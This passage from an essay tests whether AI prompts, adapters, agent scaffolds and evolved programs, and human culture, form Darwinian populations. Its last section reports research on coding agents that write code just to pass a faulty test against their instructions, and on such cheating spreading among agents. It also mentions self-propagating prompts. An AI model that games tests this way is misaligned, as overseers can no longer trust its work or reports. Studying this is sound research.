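
If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it has about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, P is 4,096 × 8 and Q is 8 × 4,096, so together they have 65,536 weights, 1/256 as many as W. People can therefore share an adapter as a small file, and one server can keep a single copy of the base model and apply a different adapter for each customer.

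Adapters have high H and V, as fine-tuned models do, and many people can afford to train one. C is probably high too, at least for average performance. Halving PQ applies an adapter at half strength, so its effect can grow gradually.

Two adapters can be merged in two ways, and each has a drawback. Averaging the products P₁Q₁ and P₂Q₂ gives a change halfway between the two, but the result may have twice the rank and need a file twice as large. Averaging P₁ with P₂ and Q₁ with Q₂ keeps the file small but can erase the effects of both adapters. For example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (−2) × (−3), so an adapter that uses the first pair has the same effect as one that uses the second, but averaging their factors gives 0 × 0. Genes don't have this problem because each has a standard place on a chromosome and keeps its function there.

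An adapter also depends on one base model. PQ can't be added to a model whose tables have a different shape. If the shapes match but the two models were pretrained separately, PQ can be added but probably does nothing useful, because the same position in the table has a different role in each model. The adapter may still work on a close relative of its base model, such as a fine-tuned version.

Adapters are weak examples of Darwinian individuals mainly because they seldom have offspring, as Laufer and colleagues found on Hugging Face. People copy and use them, so selection can make one adapter more common than another, but it rarely leads to a further design. S is probably low for shared adapters, as it is for most fine-tunes.

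### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine* is a theoretical AI that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test. They started with one coding agent, made up of a language model and a scaffold with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Its descendants could change the scaffold but not the model.

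The program keeps an archive of coding agents and, at each of 80 steps, picks a parent from it. An agent's chance of being picked rises with its test score and falls with the number of children it has, but never reaches zero. The parent examines the records of its test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code. The program tests this copy, the child, on 10 coding tasks and, if it does well enough, on 50 more. Every child that can still edit code joins the archive.

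The first agent solved 20.0 percent of the test tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and the best descendant solved 50.0 percent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the figure rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The descendants had more precise editing tools and a routine for making several attempts at a task and choosing among them.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the search with parts removed. In one version, the original agent wrote all the changes, so improved agents could not use their skill to improve their children, and progress soon slowed. Another version had no archive and always modified the latest agent that still worked, so a bad change held back everything after it. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports 39.7 percent on SWE-bench for a greedy version, which builds on the best result so far. The full program's best agent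 had two ancestors that scored below their own parents, much like the harmful mutation on the way to EQU in Avida.

H is high for scaffolds because each child starts with all of its parent's code and adds one feature. C is intermediate because a language model's edits are usually sensible, but some break the agent. S is also intermediate. All agents use the same model and face the same tasks, but chance also affects their scores. If an agent can solve half of all such tasks, its score on a 60-task test has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested the leading SWE-bench agents on 200 tasks, which reduces the standard error to 3.5 points.

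Later programs changed how parents are chosen and how they produce children. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by how productive its whole branch of the family tree is. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept that rule but gave the agent more evidence when it rewrites itself. The agent can compare its own attempts at several tasks, or compare its attempt at one task with an attempt by an agent from another lineage.

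With a Qwen model, the Mendel Gödel Machine raised the share of 60 Polyglot tasks solved from 50.8 to 93.2 percent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9 percent from the same starting point. Without comparisons between lineages, the Mendel Gödel Machine reached only 74.6 percent. These comparisons let a failing agent learn from one that succeeded, which amounts to selective horizontal transmission. Some of the improvement therefore doesn't come from differences in reproduction.

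### AlphaEvolve and the value of ancestry

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) evolves a population of programs, using a language model that is not part of that population to edit them. *EvoRank* (2026) describes how such systems work. The system takes a parent and some other programs from a database and shows them to a language model with their scores. The model edits the parts of the parent that people have marked as editable. An automatic test then scores the new program, which goes into the database. Many such systems divide the database into *islands*, partly separate populations that occasionally exchange their best programs, so that one lineage doesn't take over everywhere at once.

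According to *The Little Scientist* (2026), AlphaEvolve equalled or beat the best known solutions to about 75 percent of more than 50 mathematical problems and set new records on about 20 percent. One of its programs multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in fewer steps than Volker Strassen's method, the first improvement in 56 years. *AIChilles* (2026) cites a later system, AdaEvolve, whose programs scored 12 to 60 percent above the best human-written ones on four computing tasks.

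A good language model might write equally good programs from scratch, so beating people does not show that ancestry helped. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested this with ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve. Each method had $20 for each of nine mathematical problems. Independent attempts, which had no parents, did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve on four problems. A second method showed the model a random choice of earlier programs that ran, whatever their scores, and did at least as well on six. This method has inheritance but almost no selection until the final choice, so selecting good parents seems to have added little.

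*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier comparisons were biased towards evolution, because one evolutionary step uses about six times as many tokens as an independent attempt. The extra tokens come from the model having to read earlier programs. With equal token budgets, evolution was ahead by 5 percent or less in 12 of 15 comparisons, one of which was too close to call, and by 23 to 28 percent in the other three. Evolution's scores were still rising when the comparison ended, so its true advantage may be larger.

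Those three comparisons all involved the Heilbronn problem, which asks how to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. Programs for this problem could be improved many times in succession, whereas on the other tasks a fresh attempt was almost as good. This fits Godfrey-Smith's account of the eye, in which selection matters for designs that take many steps.

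A long series of improvements may not need a population. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten new records from a script that kept a single program and replaced it whenever a better one appeared. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) keeps a population, but a language-model agent designs and runs its own experiments before it submits a program, so more of the design work happens within one "mutation".

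### The scores compared

Strictly, the bottleneck score, B, doesn't apply to units that depend on outside machinery for copying, but we can still ask how small the inherited part is compared with the system it shapes. A short prompt can change an agent's behaviour throughout, as a mutation in an egg can change a whole body. But the agent's model doesn't grow from the prompt, so B is at most intermediate.

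| Unit | H | V | C | S | B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt in a search loop | High with small edits, lower with free rewriting | High | Intermediate, with cliffs | High with hundreds of test questions, low with 16 | Intermediate |
| Shared adapter | High | High | High on one base model | Probably low | Intermediate |
| Agent scaffold in an archive | High | Intermediate, because there are few agents | Intermediate | Intermediate | Intermediate |
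| Program in a search loop | High | High | Depends on the problem | High if the test is reliable | Low |
| Fine-tuned open-weight model | High | High | High for average performance | Low for most | Low |
| Newly pretrained frontier model | Intermediate at best | Low | Intermediate for adoption | Intermediate | Low |

The small units score higher than newly pretrained models, mainly on H and V. Their clearest advantage over fine-tuned models is in S, and it comes more from the search loop than from their size. Someone could give a thousand fine-tunes the same fair test, but it would cost more.

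The search programs differ in how much their units compete. Promptbreeder's population has a fixed size, so each new unit replaces an existing one, and α is high. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive keeps old agents, which compete only to be chosen as parents.

### Human benchmarks and short runs

Boudry objects that people set the benchmarks that determine which of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents reproduce. This makes it a case of the breeder scenario, but selection by breeders can still be strong, as dog breeding shows.

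Setting the criteria doesn't guarantee getting the intended trait, either. In one task that Oved and colleagues studied, programs had to schedule 300 database transactions to finish quickly. The scoring program didn't check whether a schedule included all of them, and the highest-scoring program scheduled only three. Selection on the score worked well, but it favoured this unwanted trick, which the 69 best programs in the worst run all used.

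Some newer systems also allow changes to how agents are evaluated or modified. The Red Queen Gödel Machine (2026), cited in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), evolves agents together with their evaluators. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, which can edit the procedure that modifies them.

The small scale of these searches is a more serious limitation. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 agents in about two weeks, and each run of the Mendel version produced 24, whereas the Avida populations went through millions of programs. A search that uses a language model needs far fewer attempts, but selection also contributes less to the result. If new agents were improvements as often as Hu and Tang's later rewrites were, a run of 24 would include between one and nine improvements.

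So few runs also make it hard to know which method is better. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary methods 40 times each on five tasks. On one task, the method that did worst when judged by a single run did best when judged by its top result from 40. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their budget limited them to few independent runs, so the Mendel Gödel Machine's lead over its predecessor is uncertain.

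### Units that depend on a host

Prompts, adapters and scaffolds all depend on a language model, which usually stays the same throughout a search. Viruses such as HIV depend on cells and still evolve well, as do *plasmids*, the small rings of DNA that bacteria exchange. They don't need the host to evolve at the same pace. A virus can go through many generations within one animal's lifetime, while the animal is part of its environment. Likewise, prompts can go through many generations while a model stays in service for a year.

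Moving a prompt or scaffold to a different model is a harder test. Prompts that GEPA evolved on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts evolved on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Zhang and colleagues switched it to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 percent of the tasks, compared with 19.0 percent for the original agent using the same model. Such prompts and scaffolds resemble plasmids that can live in many species of bacteria, whereas an adapter works only with its own base model and falls out of use when that model does.

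A few searches also change the model. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, prompts evolve while reinforcement learning alters the weights. *Dual-Loop Agent Specialization* (2026) also adapts the weights, alongside a "genotype" of prompts, tools, skills and examples. The prompts and the model are then part of each other's environment, like the acacias and their ants. However, the model changes through training, not by leaving more offspring than other models.

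Dependence on a host limits what some units can become. A virus brings genes for proteins that its host could not otherwise make, but a prompt mostly draws on abilities that the model already has. Code can add more because it can do calculations and checks that the model would often get wrong. Gideoni and colleagues found that the range of possible solutions mattered more than the search method. When they reformulated one mathematical problem to allow a wider range, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods found the same better answer. A search that can change only prompts will probably run out of improvements sooner than one that can also change code.

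## What the test says about culture and memes

Prompts and computer code are part of human culture, and the idea that culture evolves much as living things do dates back to Darwin. He wrote in 1871 that languages and species form in ways that are "curiously parallel". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* notes that he also thought natural selection could act on things other than organisms, using language as his example.

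In 1976, the biologist Richard Dawkins proposed that culture has a counterpart to the gene, which he called the *meme*. A meme is an idea, song, fashion or other cultural item that varies and that people copy from one another by imitation. Memes compete for places in people's minds. Dawkins called anything that can be copied, including a gene, a *replicator*. He predicted, in a passage quoted in *Universal Darwinism and Human History*, that any new kind of replicator would tend to take over and start its own kind of evolution.

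Culture could contain Darwinian populations even if no idea was ever copied exactly from one mind to another, because Godfrey-Smith's framework doesn't require replicators. But the framework does require parents and offspring, which can be hard to identify in culture.

### People or ideas as the population

Abrantes, in *Culture and Transitions in Individuality*, takes two main ways to define a cultural population from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book. In the first, the members are people, and their habits are among their traits. Reproduction means having children, who learn some of those habits from their parents. If families that boil their water raise more children, and those children learn to boil water, the habit spreads by ordinary natural selection.

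In the second, the members are the cultural items themselves. An item reproduces when one person's behaviour leads another to behave the same way. Godfrey-Smith's example is someone who uses a turntable as a musical instrument and whose listeners start doing it too. He thought that calling the first performance the parent of the later ones was not quite accurate, but close to the truth.

The same practice can fail in a population of people and succeed in a population of cultural items. Monks who keep a vow of celibacy leave no children, so the vow has a fitness of zero as a trait of people. As a cultural item, it can still have many offspring if the monks persuade enough young men to join them.

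Whole groups could also be the members of a Darwinian population, with one tribe founding others that share its customs. Godfrey-Smith considers most such cases marginal, because groups usually grow, persist or die out without founding new groups. Abrantes thinks he is too strict. If people conform to their neighbours, people within a group become more alike while differences between groups last. Competition may then shift from individuals to groups, much as it shifted from cells to bodies in the evolution of animals. This gives groups a higher V, but V can't make up for a lack of offspring. Abrantes suggests counting persistence as a form of reproduction, and admits that groups may still be marginal on the measures of reproduction.

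### Three ways to learn from neighbours

Whether cultural items have parents depends on how people learn. Godfrey-Smith compared three rules a person might follow. Suppose a farmer has four neighbours. Last year three of them grew barley, and the fourth grew rye and earned the most.

- *Imitate your best neighbour*: the farmer grows rye. The neighbour's rye growing is the parent of the farmer's.
- *Copy the common*: the farmer grows barley. No single neighbour's choice is the parent, because the farmer would still have chosen barley if any one of the three had grown something else.
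- *Best response*: the farmer works out what would have paid best given what the neighbours grew. With so much barley on the market, the answer might be oats, which nobody grew.

The farmers' choices form a Darwinian population only under the first rule, because a successful choice can have descendants that branch out through the whole district, as a successful bacterium can. Under the second rule, a crop can become universal without any lines of descent, and under the third it can appear without a parent.

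Greater intelligence can therefore make culture more Darwinian or less. Godfrey-Smith imagines biological evolution producing the rules for choosing behaviour in order of sophistication, from copying common behaviour to imitating whoever does best and then to working out the best response. The pool of behaviours would start out non-Darwinian, become Darwinian and then stop being Darwinian.

Lines of descent also weaken as people draw on more sources and rework what they learn, because the result resembles any one source less. Massimo Pigliucci's 2009 review of the book describes this as a fall in H. The review also explains that unequal power lowers S, since a tune may spread because a record company controls advertising and distribution as well as because people like it. Godfrey-Smith concluded that "Darwinism is not likely to unify and transform the social sciences", though he accepted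 that some cultural processes are Darwinian.

Nettle (2017), in *Hanging On To The Edges*, reaches a similar view from the practice of modelling culture. He thinks the differences among cultural cases seriously weaken the hope of a single Darwinian theory, because some cases are much more like genetic inheritance than others.

### Attraction without copying

The anthropologist Dan Sperber raises a more basic objection, that people often don't copy at all. They use what they see or hear as evidence to build their own version. A student who takes notes from a lecturer's misspelled slide will usually write the word correctly. Copying the slide exactly would have passed the mistake on like a mutation.

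Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, give the example of a child learning the word "dog". The child can imitate the sound, but can't observe the meaning. Someone points out a terrier, and the child has to work out that the word also covers poodles but not cats. H can therefore differ between a word's sound, which the child largely copies, and its meaning, which the child reconstructs.

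Reconstruction can still keep a tradition stable if people tend to make the same changes. Children hear "red" applied to many shades, but human colour vision makes some of those shades stand out, so different children settle on nearly the same typical red. Claidière and colleagues call a point of convergence like this an *attractor*, and the tendency to move towards it *cultural attraction*. No shade of crimson stands out in this way, and people differ more about what "crimson" means.

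Attractors can come from local circumstances as well as human biology. An earlier cultural change can also create one, since people interpret new things in terms of customs they already have.

Attraction can even produce something that looks designed. People are very sensitive to a direct gaze, and portraits tend over time to show the sitter looking straight at the viewer in cultures where painters are free to choose. Natural selection shaped the human response to eyes, but the portraits need not have undergone selection themselves.

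Traditions can keep changing while remaining recognisable, even if everyone converges on the same attractors. The models in *Culture without copying or selection* become permanently stable when a single factor directs all the changes, but in real cases several factors usually act at once and vary over time, and chance also plays a part.

### Dividing the change with the Price equation

The Price equation can separate attraction from selection. Collins explains in *Doing cultural evolution right* that Claire El Mouden and colleagues used it as a general framework for cultural change. Attraction belongs to the transmission term, because it makes offspring differ from their parents in a consistent direction.

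Claidière and colleagues use a different tool, a table of how each type of item affects the future number of every type. In one of their invented examples, some people in an English-speaking community pronounce the Latin word "data" as "dar-ta", as in Latin, and others say "day-ta", which fits English better. Listeners who hear "dar-ta" often switch to "day-ta", but few switch the other way.

| Each use of | Later uses of "dar-ta" | Later uses of "day-ta" | Total |
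| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "dar-ta" | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| "day-ta" | 0.1 | 5 | 5.1 |

In their simulation, "day-ta" starts at 0.1 percent of uses and settles at 86 percent. To put this into the Price equation, let z be 1 for "day-ta" and 0 for "dar-ta", so the average of z is the share of "day-ta". Let w be the total number of later uses that each use causes.

In the first step, the share of "day-ta" rises from 0.1 to 44.5 percent. The selection term is −0.0004 and the transmission term is 0.444, so attraction accounts for the whole rise. Once the share settles at 86 percent, the selection term is −0.082 and the transmission term is 0.082. "Day-ta" has the lower fitness because each use of "dar-ta" leads to more talk about data than a use of "day-ta" does. Selection alone would therefore lower the share of "day-ta" by about eight percentage points per step, but attraction restores those points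 and keeps "day-ta" the more common pronunciation.

The result depends partly on what counts as an offspring. If only later uses of the same pronunciation count, both types have five offspring and selection favours neither. Either way, the success of "day-ta" doesn't come from selection.

Claidière and colleagues treat selection as a special case of attraction, in which items affect the future mainly by producing more of their own type. Their folktale example shows how far a tradition can be from that case. Each person who remembers the tale tells it to six listeners, and a listener has to hear it five times to remember it. Every remembered version therefore draws on five tellings, possibly by five different people. The number of people who know the tale grows by a factor of 6/5 with each round of telling. If listeners needed seven hearings, the factor would be 6/7 and the tale would die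 out.

We can simplify the folktale into a case of selection if we treat the remembered versions as the population and ignore how the telling works. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* argues that this kind of simplification is always possible, because a broad enough definition of "Darwinian" will fit any cultural case. The question is then whether the comparison with genes helps to explain the case or hides something important. In the "data" example, it would hide the main cause, the English sound system.

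### Reliable traditions from unreliable learners

Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd, who model cultural change with methods from population genetics, replied that a population can have reliable inheritance even if its members learn badly. Learners can compare several people, so that one person's mistakes cancel out another's, or they can all prefer to learn from the same few people.

Suppose everyone in a fishing village ties nets with the same knot. Whenever learners look at a knot, they have a 20 percent chance of mistaking it for the only alternative. If each learner copies one person, 80 percent of the next generation ties the original knot, then 68 percent, and eventually only half, at which point the tradition has disappeared. Now suppose each learner looks at five people and ties whichever knot seems more common. Only 6 percent of the first generation get it wrong, and the share tying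 the original knot settles at about 85 percent.

This answers the objection that poor copying must destroy a tradition. But the rule that preserves the knot is a form of copying what is common, so no particular knot has a parent and the knots don't form lines of descent. This is true even though the village as a whole closely resembles the previous generation. High fidelity in a population is therefore not enough to make its cultural items Darwinian individuals.

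Conformity also makes improvement harder. In *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*, Houkes (2012) makes this argument about tools such as arrowheads. Suppose one villager in 100 invents a better knot, and learners now see every knot correctly. A learner who copied one person at random would have a 1 in 100 chance of picking it up. A conformist learner who looked at five people would pick it up only if at least three of them used it, and the chance of that is about 1 in 100,000. Learning from the most successful people avoids this problem. Better knots then have more offspring and badly tied ones have few, so selection both corrects mistakes and spreads improvements.

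Attractors can help selection too. If people's reconstructions of a song converge on a few distinct versions, those versions stay recognisable long enough for one to spread at the others' expense. Dennett, in *Perspectives on Cultural Evolution*, compares the effect to turning a continuous signal into a digital one. This works only when there are several attractors, because with just one, every version converges on the same form and there is no variation left for selection to act on.

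### Dennett's memes and the growth of design

Daniel Dennett defends memes without insisting on exact copying. His best example is words, which nobody designed and which people use without knowing how they came about. Recordings made in the home of the researcher Deb Roy showed that his son heard a word about five times, on average, before trying to say it. A word in a child's mind thus has several parents, the utterances the child heard. In an exchange with colleagues, Dennett argued that this still counts as reproduction, because a change in pronunciation or meaning among those utterances can pass to the child's version of the word.

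In *The De-Darwinizing of Cultural Change*, Dennett thinks memes explain early culture best. Our ancestors, he says, took up language without first seeing what it was good for. Words spread among them and gave them new abilities, including the ability to think about and improve what they were doing. Culture then became less Darwinian as people came to understand it. His example of the opposite extreme is Alan Turing's computer, for which the idea and the drawings came before the machine. Most culture lies in between, since people often succeed by luck or habit and explain their success afterwards.

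Godfrey-Smith uses similar dimensions in *SFI Cultural Evolution Workshop*, his summary of a 2014 workshop at the Santa Fe Institute. He considers culture most Darwinian when people understand little of what they pass on, no central authority directs it, and it changes in small steps. A centralised society can still improve by trial and error, but it then resembles a single learning animal more than a population.

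Two other participants doubted that culture is becoming less Darwinian. Susan Blackmore, who has developed the theory of memes since the 1990s, argued that technology makes copying more accurate and is starting to take over the designer's work. Peter Richerson, Boyd's long-time co-author, called Silicon Valley a "Darwinian pressure cooker", in which start-ups recombine old designs and markets eliminate most of the results. Dennett replied that the process is closer to what Darwin called methodical selection, which animal breeders practise, because knowledgeable people narrow the search from the start.

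These positions mostly concern different parameters. Printing and computers have raised H, and markets can raise α, but engineers' understanding leaves less for selection to explain. A culture can therefore move towards the paradigm case on some parameters while human design explains more of its change.

### A fish hook on the five parameters

Fish hooks can fall almost anywhere in this range. Claidière and colleagues note that fishermen's hooks suit the local fish partly because of trial and error and partly because makers imagine what a different size or shape would do. Suppose each new hook maker in a village copies a hook belonging to whoever caught the most fish last season. A hook reproduces when someone uses it as the pattern for another.

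H is high, because a maker can hold the two hooks side by side and correct mistakes. V is intermediate, because carving by hand produces many small differences but few new shapes. C is high for the width of the hook, because a slightly wider one catches slightly fewer small fish, but low for thickness near the point where bone snaps. α is fairly high if fishermen carry only a few hooks each, because one design then displaces another.

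S depends on why the best fisherman did so well. If he had the best hook, the hook succeeded because of its intrinsic features. If he had the best fishing spot, makers will still copy his hook, and a poor design may spread. S would be higher in a village where everyone fished from the same rocks. Even so, these hooks form a clear Darwinian population, and many small improvements could add up over generations.

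Small changes in how people learn would alter that verdict. If makers copied the most common hook, the design would remain stable, but no hook would have a single parent. If each maker studied ten hooks and combined their best features with his own ideas, H would fall for any one line of descent, though the hooks might improve faster. If a company designed a steel hook from measurements of fish jaws, the hook might have no parent at all. If the company then sold it in every shop, it would outsell the others partly because it was so widely available, so S would be lower too.

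### Common ground and experiments

The ten participants at the Santa Fe workshop included Boyd, Henrich, Richerson, Sperber, Claidière, Dennett, Blackmore and Godfrey-Smith. Each had to present another participant's work to the group. In his own summary, Richerson called the remaining disagreements "relatively modest".

They agreed that cultural change can be Darwinian to different degrees and that intermediate cases are not defective. They also agreed that harmful customs can persist, and that people benefit from many tools and customs they don't understand, just as animals benefit from their organs. Sperber and Boyd even thought that obscurity can help a custom spread, because people who can't judge it for themselves have to rely on those who taught them.

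Part of the earlier dispute came from looking at different scales. Sperber starts with what happens between two people, where reconstruction is easy to see. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich ask how a new bow or taboo spreads through a whole society, where the result may look like copying. Godfrey-Smith argued in his 2012 paper *Darwinism and cultural change* that different explanations suit different scales, but he doesn't think this resolves the whole dispute. If people usually understand their options well enough to choose and design good tools for themselves, improvements can accumulate without imitation and selection. How much people understand is an empirical question, on which Boyd and Kim Sterelny disagreed at the workshop.

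In *Cultural Selection*, Lewens (2024) argues that selection isn't necessary to explain why practices become well suited to their purposes, and he combines selection with attraction and human agency. This combination seems right for the fish hook, since a maker may choose a good pattern and then improve it.

Experiments have so far provided better evidence for transformation than for selection. In a typical *transmission chain*, one person reads a story and retells it, the next person retells that version, and so on. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* points out that such experiments have rarely tested selection. Each participant usually receives only one version, so they have nothing to choose between.

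Chains of animals can also show attraction. Claidière and colleagues cite an experiment on zebra finches, which learn their songs from older birds. A finch that grows up alone sings an abnormal song. Young finches that learned from such a bird changed the song slightly, and after a few generations of learners it had become much like the song of wild finches, although none of the birds had ever heard a normal song.

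An experiment comparing selection with transformation would have to let people choose what to pass on and record how they change it. Suppose the stories on offer average 200 words, participants choose ones that average 180, and their retellings average 150. Selection has shortened the average story by 20 words, and transformation has shortened it by another 30.

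## Behaviours and texts that spread among AI agents

Habits and texts can also spread among AI agents, although the agents' weights stay fixed while they work. The population then consists of the habits or texts. As in human culture, a habit reproduces when one agent picks it up from another, and a text reproduces when an agent copies or retells it. But copies of one model share dispositions, so similar circumstances can produce the same behaviour in thousands of agents even if nothing passes between them.

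### Cheating in teams of coding agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them instances of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents wrote programs for problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions forbade code written just to pass particular tests and told them to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified. An agent cheated if it wrote code just to pass the faulty test.

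Seven percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' code, with a label on each piece showing whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over the next three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. When planted honest agents warned the others about the faulty test, the share was 12 percent after three rounds.

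In several experiments, Vaid gave agents the same planted record and changed one feature at a time, so exposure clearly caused much of this cheating. Not every model was susceptible, however. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

### Inherited habit or shared disposition

Much of the cheating seems to be behaviour that agents already knew and that something prompted, much as people who yawn after seeing someone else yawn already knew how. When one added sentence said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, although they had seen no cheating. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated. Some agents also cheated after seeing only honest teammates fail.

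The label on a cheat also affected whether agents cheated. In one experiment, 96 percent of agents cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, but only 68 percent did when they also read that an audit had reversed the acceptance. The code was identical in both cases, so the difference came from what agents could infer about whether cheating was allowed.

The cheating also did not last well. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

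Other results suggest that agents learn something from the cheats they see. Cheating among lone agents rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60 when they saw a working cheat with no label or author. Agents were much more likely to follow a cheat written by another agent than one written by the experimenters (48 of 84 against 11 of 84). Some cheats therefore seem to have more offspring because of how they are written.

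For selection to work on those differences, new cheats would have to resemble the particular cheats that prompted them. Suppose agents can cheat in two styles, A and B. If agents that saw A used A in 80 percent of their cheats, and agents that saw B used A in 30 percent, the difference of 50 percentage points would be a measure of heredity. If both groups used A in 60 percent, seeing a cheat would only have triggered a disposition they shared. Vaid measured how often agents cheated, which doesn't distinguish these cases, though the cheaters in the first experiment all wrote original code.

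*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of inheritance. The researchers trained small models that learned to cheat, then gave those models' code to other models as examples. On hard problems, cheating sometimes continued along a chain of agents after the original cheater had left. In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, the cheats came with increasingly frequent and persuasive justifications.

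Later code in such a chain could also be more contagious. Hu and colleagues looked at problems that the model Qwen3 235B had failed at first. It went on to cheat on 16 percent of these problems after reading ten examples from an original cheater, and on 79 percent after reading ten from the sixth agent in a chain. However, the original cheater was a small model and the sixth agent was Gemini 3.1 Pro, so part of the increase may come from the change of author. The justifications could also have improved without selection, if each agent tended to add explanations to whatever code it received.

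Hu and colleagues calculated when a rare cheat will become more common:

R = kθ/u

Each agent reads k earlier solutions that passed the tests. The chance that it cheats successfully is θ if exactly one of them is a cheat, and the chance that it passes honestly is u if none is. Cheating spreads if R = kθ/u is above 1 and declines if it is below 1. With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, R is 0.63 on problems that agents solve honestly 80 percent of the time (u = 0.8) and 1.67 on problems they solve honestly 30 percent of the time (u = 0.3). Honest solutions and cheats compete for places among the examples that later agents read, so this is reproductive competition (α).

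### Texts passed from model to model

Researchers have also run transmission chains like those with human storytellers. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, used six models that are now old. Each chain had 50 steps, and at every step a model rephrased the text it received, took inspiration from it or continued it. The researchers started from 20 human-written texts and tracked toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. For each property, they fitted a straight line:

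final value = I + s × initial value

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process leads to a fixed value, I/(1 − s). Perez and colleagues treat this value as the position of an attractor and call 1 − s its strength. If I is 60 words and s is 0.4, the attractor is at 100 words, and a text of 200 words shrinks to 140 after 50 steps and 116 after 100.

The slope s also shows how much of the initial difference between texts survives, so it can serve as a measure of heredity (H). If s is 0.4 after 50 steps and every step loses the same proportion, each step preserves about 98 percent of the difference. H can be high from one text to the next even though most of the original variation eventually disappears.

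Perez and colleagues found an attractor by this definition for every model, task and property. The definition is loose, because s would also be zero if the chains ended at random values unrelated to their starting values. The evidence is stronger for toxicity, which quickly converged to values near zero. Positivity in the Llama chains split into two clusters, which a single line can't describe. Attraction was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. Its direction also depended on the model, as texts tended to get shorter with GPT-3.5 and longer with GPT-4o mini.

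In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models repeatedly rephrase sentences or translate them back and forth. Some chains ended up repeating a small set of sentences, while others were still producing new ones when the experiment stopped, so there is no single speed of convergence. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) estimates that 95 percent of convergence is complete by the 17th generation, but in that experiment each generation was retrained on the previous one's output, so the weights changed.

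Conversations can drift in a similar way. Ko and Geiping (2026, *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. When a model debated a copy of itself, it settled into a characteristic style whatever the topic. When different models debated, Claude 4.5 Haiku drew its partners towards its own style, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. A mixed population of agents could therefore have several such attractor styles, with some models influencing their partners more than others.

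Like most chains with people, these chains can't show selection, because each text has exactly one successor. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes self-propagating prompts, which lead agents to pass them on, as a "real but currently limited risk" and reports that their content tends to drift even while they keep spreading.

### Shared skills

Outside the laboratory, the best-documented copying involves *skills*. A skill is a folder containing instructions for a particular task, usually in a file named SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts. Installing a skill copies its folder to the agent's file system (*@skills*, 2026). *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) reports over two million listings on one marketplace, four times as many as six months earlier. Reuse mostly means copying and editing the files, so a skill can have both exact copies and modified descendants.

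The number of files isn't a good measure of spread, though, because a program can write thousands of skills from scratch without any earlier skill reproducing. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) found that one contributor had supplied 17,284 skills, 12.9 percent of its collection, and that at least 14.4 percent of the skills showed signs of AI generation.

Popularity may not reflect quality either. In the registry for OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent, the top tenth of skills received 47 percent of downloads, according to *After the Party* (2026). Once the researchers controlled for a skill's age and when it was created, neither its size nor its downloads reliably predicted whether it stayed listed. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) reports that marketplaces mainly rate safety, quality and readiness, and don't directly test whether a skill works in new settings.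 S is therefore probably low, although people can remove a skill if they try it and find it useless.

Skills also compete for space. Each installed skill adds a description of 50 to 280 tokens to the agent's standing instructions, so a hundred skills would add 5,000 to 28,000 tokens. The agent reads the rest of a skill only if the description seems relevant to its task. It could therefore use a skill with a broad, attractive description more often than a better skill with a vague one.

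### Moltbook and the hidden message board

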